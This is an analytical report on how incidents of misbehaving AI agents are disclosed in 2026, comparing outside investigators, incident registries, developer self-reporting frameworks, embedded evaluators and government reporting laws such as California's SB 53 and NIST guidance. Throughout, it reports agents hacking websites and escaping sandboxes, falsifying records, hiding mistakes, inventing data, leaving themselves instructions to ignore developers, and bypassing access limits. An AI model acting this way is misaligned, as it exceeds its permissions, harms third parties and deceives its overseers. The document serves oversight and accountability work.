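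OpenAI's explanation, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), was that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment is AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended, and OpenAI had usually described it in the technical documents it publishes with new models. It had handled the Hugging Face case, by contrast, through its ordinary process for security breaches. The distinction is partly reasonable, since the wiki held no secrets and few people used it, but it does not explain why OpenAI would decline to answer a direct question from Congress, if Ryan's account is right. It would also be harder to defend now, because the episode appears to fit the definition of a control incident that NIST and its partner agencies published six weeks later, which does not require harm.

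The company promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use. It said it was working with dozens of regulators and was still notifying others its models had affected in lesser ways. It made none of these promises before the Nightingale report.

Other people soon joined the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. By 10 September, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts. Much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not connect most of the sites to any company.

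### Transluce's investigations

Transluce, the research lab that found the attempts on American and Canadian government websites, does similar work with more formal rules. On its *Incident Investigations* page, it commits to publishing "notable instances of AI agent activity on the public internet". By mid-October 2026 the page listed five items. Two were full reports by Transluce staff and researchers from MIT and other organisations, and the other three were labelled "Volunteer blog".

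The summaries of the volunteer posts disclose gaps in the evidence. Two, on agents that apparently searched old newspapers and analysed a jazz recording, end with the words "Model and operator unknown." The third names models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, but adds that the evidence does not establish that any attempt succeeded. Readers can therefore tell a lead from a finding before opening the post, as long as anyone who copies the entry into another database also copies these caveats.

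The first full report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), examined the public records of a free service that scans web addresses for threats. Agents had been using the service to get round limits on their own internet access. The records showed that in May and June, agents that had not been given a hacking task tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, the Data USA statistics site and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare after failing to fetch data by ordinary means.

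The team had higher confidence that agents were behind the activity from 6 March 2026 onwards, and only moderate confidence that they were behind cruder attempts in November 2025. It assessed separately who ran the agents. It linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the group of agents that had used the wiki, because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but it did not make that direct link for the New Mexico library.

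The second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), drew partly on a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that holds civil rights statistics, and at one point they tried and failed to get past its normal filters. The queries matched a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, which came from a public Google test of web research. More than 10,000 of the queries carried a tag beginning with "oai".

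Transluce told the department on 25 September, five days before publishing its report, and a spokesperson said the department had seen no effect on its services. The Canadian attempts were smaller. Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests over two days, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them were attempted attacks. Transluce wrote that it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics resembled activity it had attributed to the company. Business Standard's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that Transluce notified the Canadian government two days before publication. Canada's cyber security centre said it had no indication of a compromise, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

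This sequence gives a site's owner time to check its own logs, which outsiders can't see, and to tell readers whether the attempt did any damage. The Nightingale researchers were warier of the developer. They and Reuters refused OpenAI's request to see the report before publication, which kept the company from shaping the story but also lost them a chance to catch mistakes.

### Ledgers designed for agents

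Investigations produce detailed accounts of a few events. A ledger records many events in the same form so that people can compare them. The general databases are poorly suited to comparing incidents that involve agents. AIID's basic record has no required field for the agent's permissions or for whether anyone attacked it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry, AIR, that had 487 records on 5 September 2026, covering events disclosed since 2022. To qualify, an event must involve generative AI or a physical autonomous system, such as a robot, and at least one feature specific to agents, such as the use of tools or authority delegated by a person. The system may have acted itself, been the target of an attack, produced output that a person acted on, or undergone a security test with defined limits. AIR excludes deepfakes, studies of biased output,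 disputes over training data and most attempts to coax forbidden text out of a chatbot.

Every record needs a word-for-word supporting quotation and at least one source that the curators have retrieved. They held back 52 leads that failed this test. A search of 17 kinds of source produced 602 candidates, and the curators removed 115 duplicates by hand after reviewing each proposed match. The pooled site ai-incidents.eu still lacks this merging. A campaign with many victims gets one record.

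The table shows some of AIR's main fields. The last column applies them to the wiki incident as an illustration.

| Field | What the curators record | The wiki incident |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure class | Attack seen in real use, failure without an attacker, reported vulnerability, or research demonstration | Failure without an attacker |
| Causal role | Whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output that a person acted on | The agents acted |
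| Realised harm | Whether a real party suffered a consequence | Probably yes: a moderator had to clear the pages |
| Autonomy | Four levels, from assistant to fully autonomous | One of the top two: the agents had an assigned task, but nobody approved each step |
| Attack surface | One or more of 12 kinds of system | Probably browser agent and multi-agent system |
| Guardrail | The controls that the source describes, and whether the agent got past them | The block on writing to the internet, which failed |

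The harm field separates events that would otherwise all be called incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody had documented a customer losing any. AIR's curators mark the first as realised harm and the second as a demonstration. Across the registry, only five of the 285 records of reported vulnerabilities or research demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker.

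Incident records can help people who design safety tests find gaps in them. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case began with an attacker planting an instruction. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database or take over a wiki unprompted.

The extra fields are limited by the public sources behind them. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources lack information on how the safety controls performed, and AIR has no information for any record on the extent of the agent's tool access. One curator assigned the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so the review does not measure how often two people labeling independently would agree.

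Smaller efforts require less for each entry. Manifold Security's Agent Incident Ledger tracks disclosure lags and totals by company. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a dashboard that the security blogger Paolo Passeri launched on 8 October, covers reported cases in which agents escaped an isolated test environment, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorisation. It charts them by company, agent, technique and means of entry, and anyone can download the data. An event that involves two companies counts once for each, so the company figures can add up to more than the number of events. One person can keep a list like this current, but relies on others to establish the facts.

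Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 16 September that two new hotlines allow AI agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. An agent inside a group might notice something that no outsider could, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. But an agent in that position might not use a hotline, and any report it made would need careful checking, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police shows.

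### Objections to working from outside

Outsiders can rarely prove who was running an agent, and the clues investigators use, such as usernames and tags in web requests, are easy to fake. A wrong guess could damage a company's reputation or let the real operator escape notice. The best approach so far is to state the confidence of each claim and publish the data behind it, as Transluce does. The wiki attribution held up, but it had unusually good evidence in the visits from OpenAI's offices, and most of the Swarmchasers' finds have nothing comparable. An entry with no named operator is still useful because the website's owner can close the gap without knowing whose agent found it.

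Specialist ledgers work better alongside a general database than in place of one. Their narrow scope is a fair reason not to use them as the main record of AI harm. Transluce's investigations cover agents on the public internet, and AIR would have no place for the doctored video of a Slovenian surgeon that AIID recorded in November. A general database, though, is a poor place for specialist fields such as autonomy and guardrails. They would be meaningless for a doctored video, and if the database required them for every entry, most would be left blank.

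Commercial interest is harder to dismiss. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it stands to gain if customers find agents alarming. They planned a corrections process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. In their favour, they quote the source for each record, include every merging decision in the accompanying files, and warn readers not to use the counts to rank companies or estimate risk. Readers still can't easily check what the curators never looked for. The largest single source is one independent security researcher's site, and leaving it out raises the share of realised harm from 24% to 31% among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted.

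The most serious limit on independent investigators is that they see only what agents leave in public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that on 14 June agents tried to register an account with the scanning service, and account holders can make their scans private. A successful break-in could therefore be missing from the records that Transluce searched. Transluce found no evidence that the attempts on the Australian institute had exploited a weakness, only that agents had obtained a public file through a test server. On the day Transluce published its findings, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. Transluce thinks the two episodes probably overlap.

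A week later the security firm Asymmetric Security reported on its own 48-hour inquiry, which also used only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had reached staging environments, the private copies of websites that owners use for testing. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Only the agencies' logs and OpenAI's records could settle that.

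## The case for disclosure by the developers themselves

Developers hold the records that Asymmetric Security lacked. Their staff can read an agent's instructions, its written reasoning and every step it took, including steps inside systems that no outsider can reach. They see failures during training, often before the public has heard of the model. They can also test an explanation for a failure, for example by changing a badly designed task and running the model again.

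*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the cases OpenAI published on 16 September. Three of them took place entirely on the company's own systems. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it wrote to keep track of its work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. In another, models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for their later selves to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. In a third, models OpenAI meant to keep apart swapped requests and answers through an internal store of software. The Nightingale and Transluce researchers search the public internet, so they could not have found any of these.

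The other three cases left traces elsewhere. A model used a software access key it had found exposed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites, in one case to have something to cite. Agents working together put a workbook on such a site, although their instructions allowed only local files. But a stranger who found one of the files would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had uploaded it, let alone one of OpenAI's.

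Developers are also best placed to work out what caused an incident. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the year's incidents. Kai Chen, an alignment research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that weak controls were part of the explanation, but that the models had also advanced faster than the company expected. Outsiders can't judge how much each cause mattered without the company's records.

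In a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI argues that published cases may also warn other developers of problems they will meet when their own systems reach similar capabilities.

### How OpenAI's framework works

Before September, OpenAI often waited until it had several cases to report together. It now admits that this was "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki incident.

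The process starts when an employee flags a suspected case, which anyone at the company may do. Staff from the safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. They don't have to publish every odd output. They put each case on one of three tracks:

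- *Ready for disclosure* is for cases that need little further investigation. OpenAI aims to publish these within six business days.
- *Minor investigation* is for cases that need more technical review. The target is 12 business days.
- *Larger investigation* is for complex cases, generally those involving third parties. OpenAI has set no fixed period for these.

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but may delay the details for security or legal reasons. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership, so any dispute stays inside the company.

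Each OpenAI incident report covers what happened, any harm, how the company found the behaviour and what it will do about it (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI has committed to publishing even when it can't yet explain or prevent the behaviour, so cases with unclear causes should be published sooner.

The deadlines are weakest for the incidents in which outsiders have the most at stake. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track for larger investigations. Extra time is often reasonable in such cases, because a victim may need to repair its systems before the weakness becomes public. But that track has no deadline, so nobody can say when OpenAI is late.

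OpenAI also warned readers not to treat the reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave. IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* reports that OpenAI described the six as an initial set and not a full account of its known cases or open investigations. The warning is sound because a count of cases doesn't give a rate. For example, OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries in the case of the model that wrote instructions to itself, which would be a common fault among a thousand summaries and a very rare one among ten million.

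### One report, from the event to publication

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes one of the six cases, in which a task required an unreleased model to give the names and identification numbers of all lakes larger than five square kilometres. The model worked out the correct answer by running code, but it also had to cite a web page. Without telling the user, it uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.

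The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same episode to October 2025, when a model was being tested on how well it could cite public data. OpenAI discovered the episode on 25 May 2026 and disclosed it on 16 September.

Under the framework, the employee who noticed the upload would have flagged it. Reviewers would probably have found a fairly complete explanation and no injured party, since the file concerned lakes, which points to one of the two tracks with deadlines. Counting from the day of discovery, OpenAI would have published by 2 June on the six-day track or by 10 June on the 12-day track. It actually took 114 days. The framework would have removed most of that delay, but it would not have shortened the roughly seven months before anyone noticed the upload.

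Outsiders can check only part of this account. Anyone with the same data on lakes can confirm that the model's list was right. The hosting site could confirm the upload if it kept records, although it may have deleted a temporary file long ago. Readers depend on OpenAI to learn what the instructions were, whether anything in them permitted the upload, when staff noticed and how many other runs ended the same way. Those facts, rather than the answer about lakes, make the episode a case of misalignment.

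An outsider can check more when the model's actions involved someone else's property. The model that used the exposed key was looking for earnings figures for a California county. When it couldn't reach the source, it made up figures and presented them as the source's data. If OpenAI told the key's owner which key it was, the owner could look for the unauthorised use in the service's records. Anyone with the original question could also compare the invented figures with the genuine ones.

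### Anthropic's reviews of its own transcripts

Anthropic found most of its cases by searching old records. It began in July 2026 with its cybersecurity tests, in which the models were not meant to have internet access, and found the three break-ins that it disclosed that month. It then searched other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, with or without permission. By early October it had found no other incidents as serious as the break-ins, according to its own account, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic then looked for milder ones.

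A search like this has an advantage over waiting for employees to flag cases, because a report of finding nothing is somewhat informative when the company states which records it searched and what it was looking for. If employees flag no cases, that may only mean that nobody looked.

Anthropic's 9 October report covered the milder cases. In most, a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* lists several. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation after the university's public tool returned an error. Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that a government body charges for, once in a test and once while working for a company researcher. Several models got around a limit Anthropic had placed on its web-fetching tools.

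The visa applications belong to this group. Anthropic's report attributed them to an unreleased research model and said the model might have closed its practice copy by accident, but the report did not name the agency. The State Department said that the site was its own and that it had not processed the applications because they were incomplete.

The department could hardly have worked out from a batch of incomplete forms that a model had lost its practice copy during a test, and Anthropic could not see what happened to the forms after they arrived. Readers needed both accounts to learn why the applications existed and that they had done no damage.

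The dates are less clear. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, reports that a department official dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Hoefer mentions May and August but gives no year. If the official's dates are right, Anthropic's search in July 2026 came almost a year after the 19 applications, and about 14 months passed before it told the government about them.

Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. That fits the visa applications, but the Philadelphia police took the false murder tip more seriously than Anthropic did. Anthropic didn't name most of the affected organisations, some of which had asked not to be named, so readers can't ask them whether they agree. In response to its findings, the company cut off live internet access for all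 its internal evaluations, having previously done so for only some.

### Google and Meta

The public record contains much less about Google and Meta, mainly one episode each. Meta announced its episode itself, while Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper asked. The Indian Express lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

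OpenAI pointed out in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for such disclosures. Companies therefore differ in how hard they look and how much they publish. Readers comparing OpenAI's six cases with Google's single confirmed episode can't tell whether Google's models misbehave less or Google has disclosed less. The comparison also makes the company that publishes more look worse, which gives its rivals a reason not to disclose.

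### The company chooses the cases

The main weakness of self-disclosure is that the developer chooses which cases to disclose. OpenAI's staff flag the cases, review them, decide which to publish and settle any disagreement. OpenAI has said it wants more objective criteria and hopes to develop them with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until then, two reasonable reviewers could reach different decisions on the same case, and the public would never learn of a case that both rejected.

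The company also has reasons not to publish some cases. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when, which could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The date on which OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach is already in dispute in California's lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been preparing to sell shares to the public, so they have reason both to appear open and to avoid alarming investors. Publishing a few minor cases would serve both aims.

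None of this shows that OpenAI has hidden a serious case since September. Its first six reports include models that deceived users and ignored instructions, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out. But outsiders made the wiki incident public, which shows that the worry is realistic.

### What the November agreements cover

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. Depending on the assessment, this can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of a model saved during training, and conversations with the researchers responsible. OpenAI said the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord on advanced AI.

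METR and Transluce appeared earlier as investigators of OpenAI's agents. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against the people who control them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The table lists the initial terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview and can ask them to remove confidential evidence |
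| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; possibly a later assessment of monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed; the two sides had not yet agreed the scope of the monitoring assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
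| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo Research negotiated the clearest protections. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's paper, describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the agreement. For instance, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

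The restrictions are still considerable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may look only at the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and must send follow-up queries about confidential matters through the company. OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the article criticises are in the announcements.

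On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the pledge, partly because the evaluators can't access the company's internal chat or speak to whomever they like. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat.

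By 4 December some of the assessors were saying the same. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce said its access did not match the employee-like standard. Apollo could speak publicly about this during the pilot because it had insisted on the right to describe its constraints.

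None of the four agreements covers the choice of which cases to disclose. As thezvi points out, no assessor is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and the reporting framework is one of those commitments. METR came closest to asking for such a role when it proposed analysing internal incidents, with the Hugging Face breach as its example, but the agreed assessment concerns a single training run.

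An assessor could still come across a case that OpenAI never published. METR will see the monitoring records for its chosen run, and Apollo's original plan included looking for subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models, though Apollo's narrower assignment makes such a find less likely. Nobody is assigned to compare the cases employees flagged with those OpenAI disclosed.

A small team could make that comparison. Suppose employees flagged 60 cases in a year and OpenAI published 20. If OpenAI should also have published four of the remaining 40, an auditor who read 15 of those 40 at random would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one of the four. The auditor would need the list of flagged cases, the reasons for each decision and permission to publish a disagreement. The audit would still miss cases that no employee had flagged, as was true of the lake upload for about seven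 months.

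## The case for reporting to government

Nobody outside OpenAI compares the cases its employees flag with the cases it publishes, but a government could order that comparison. Governments can also require companies to report incidents they would rather not disclose, keep dangerous details secret, demand records and penalise companies that fail to report. The government channels open in 2026 made little use of these powers, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

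### What officials can do that others can't

Most of the evidence for compulsory reporting comes from older industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine of them in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that eight did not rely on independent databases alone. Medical device manufacturers, which must report by law, submit about 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. When reporting is voluntary, companies may not take part. Only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

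Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Data theft is easier to define than an AI agent's departure from its task, so these results support mandatory reporting in general more than they support any particular AI law.

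Officials can receive details that nobody should publish, such as a working attack method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House repeated on 3 December 2026 that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The public has to take that assessment on trust, but it comes from someone other than the companies.

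Officials can also investigate without the company's permission. The three outsiders who examined the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had handled the early signs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. California's attorney general opened his own investigation, which led to the November lawsuit. But he acted on what the companies had already made public, so the case shows the value of legal powers more clearly than that of a reporting channel.

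A government channel that relies on the public for reports will receive few. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Official channels for AI therefore depend mainly on companies, as do the developers' own pages, but a company can break the law by failing to report to an official channel.

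### Seven choices in designing a channel

Wei and Heim break a reporting system down into seven choices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and the federal guidance of October 2026 differ on most of them:

- *Policy goal.* A system can help people learn from failures or hold someone accountable for them. SB 53 carries penalties, though its designers also wanted evidence for later laws. The federal guidance is for learning.
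- *Who reports, and to whom.* In California, developers and members of the public report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Under the federal guidance, developers report to NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), neither of which regulates AI companies.
- *Type of incident.* Wei and Heim separate safety incidents, in which an AI system harms people, from security incidents, in which someone attacks the AI system, and from violations of rights. SB 53 covers safety and some security incidents. The EU's AI Act puts safety and rights in one definition.
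- *How far the danger went.* A flaw in a system is a hazard, and exposing it to the outside world creates a situation. After that comes a near miss or a harm. SB 53 mostly requires harm, while the federal guidance includes near misses.
- *Enforcement.* SB 53 is compulsory and the federal guidance is voluntary.
- *Anonymity.* Reports can be open, confidential or anonymous. California's are confidential.
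- *What follows a report.* The recipient may share lessons with other companies, inform the public, order an audit or take enforcement action.

A company that expects a fine will tell a regulator as little as it can. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest building separate systems for each. Agencies without regulatory powers usually run the learning systems, as NASA does for American aviation, because people who report to them have less to fear. Regulators may also be reluctant to invite reports that make their own supervision look poor.

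By this reasoning, a compulsory channel for serious harm could work alongside a voluntary one for lesser events. The United States now has roughly that arrangement, although nobody planned it as a whole and the compulsory channel covers only certain states.

### The rules so far

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
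| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports; incident reports are confidential |
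| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state | Developers' safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (enacted in 2024) | Providers of AI systems that the article covers | A "serious incident", which can involve safety or rights | Early notice, with details to follow | National regulators | No duty to share lessons across the industry |
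| US federal guidance (October 2026, voluntary) | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | A control incident or near miss | None fixed | NIST, the NSA and affected parties | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible |
| H.R. 9477 (a bill in Congress) | Developers that the government designates | Specified dangerous behaviours and security failures | 7 days, with later updates | Secretary of Commerce | Nothing; the bill shields reports from disclosure |

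The details of New York's law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in December 2026.

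National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what counts as a critical safety incident in California. There are four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury;
2. a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury;
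3. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get round safety controls.

A large developer (one with yearly revenue above $500 million) can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, which is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

Lawmakers had considered a stricter version. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, their concessions included limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removing contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The law still protects employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities that they believe, in good faith, that a developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. This protection is the law's main safeguard against a company that hides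 an incident, but it would probably not cover the staff of an outside testing firm such as Irregular, which ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the basic bargain of California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check those practices. This is meant to give lawmakers evidence before they write stricter rules. The approach depends on officials receiving that evidence, and Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents.

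### The Hugging Face breach as a test

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It fit none of the law's four kinds of incident. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first two, and the theft of some datasets and credentials was far short of the catastrophe required for the third. The fourth came closest, because some of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, but the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

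Excluding test results has a sensible purpose, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and an office that received every result would learn little from most of them. In 2026, however, agents escaped during tests. At least five of the nine cases in the Associated Press timeline happened during tests, often with the usual safeguards reduced. The exclusion treats an evaluation that stays within its sandbox the same as one that ends on another company's servers, although the two pose very different problems.

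A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law, SB 53, "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with it. Both statements can be true, because if the threshold is so high that no event reaches it, an office that receives no reports can't tell whether companies are complying or hiding incidents.

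Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI had opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal, which would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal closely describes the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably leave out the German wiki, which anyone could edit and which held nothing confidential, and the visa applications filed through a public form.

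OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach and later sent the European Commission a report about the wiki. Article 73 reports go to national regulators, so these notices probably fell under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces. EU officials therefore knew of events that California officials had no right to be told about. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation, and the public still learned what had happened from the companies and outside researchers.

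A stricter threshold would not have sped up the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and went public on 21 July, before either New York's 72-hour deadline (23 July) or a 15-day deadline (4 August) would have expired. The Medicare portal case is a better argument for deadlines. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts OpenAI's notice to Australia at 84 days after the breach, or about 10 September. OpenAI wrote a month after discovering the breach, so it must have known by around 10 August, and a 15-day rule would have required a report by about 25 August.

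That report would have gone to an office in California, though, not to the Australian government. A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't apply until someone notices the event, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### What the federal government asks for

Guidance published on 16 October by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines a control incident by what the agent did, so harm to an outsider affects the incident's severity but not whether it counts. The definition applies during development, evaluation and use, so the Hugging Face breach, the wiki and the visa applications all appear to qualify.

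The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent could also make an unauthorised payment or move a machine without breaching any computer's security. The definition covers only "significant" actions, but the agencies left a scoring system for severity to future work, so companies could disagree about which actions count.

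The last three of the guidance's ten practices concern reporting. The National Law Review summarises them:

- *Affected parties.* A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those that were only a route to the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding.
- *Government.* After meeting any legal duties, it should voluntarily send NIST and the NSA an account of the incident or near miss. This should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and not only the damage to computers.
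- *The public.* It should share details where appropriate. The agencies want this done "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Under the first practice, OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal would have gone directly to Australia. Under the second, a report would include the explanation that an ordinary cyberattack report would omit.

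In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is written for the laboratories and not for their victims. By the author's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and the true number is probably above 80. About half reached an outside party. The author also criticises the exclusion of agents that attackers have tricked, since the victim suffers the same damage. Mitiga has an interest in this criticism because it sells security services to such organisations, but the criticism is fair. The narrower definition suits researchers who want to know when agents depart from their instructions unprompted. Victims need a channel that accepts both kinds of case, and the existing duty to report cyberattacks to CISA covers only some victims.

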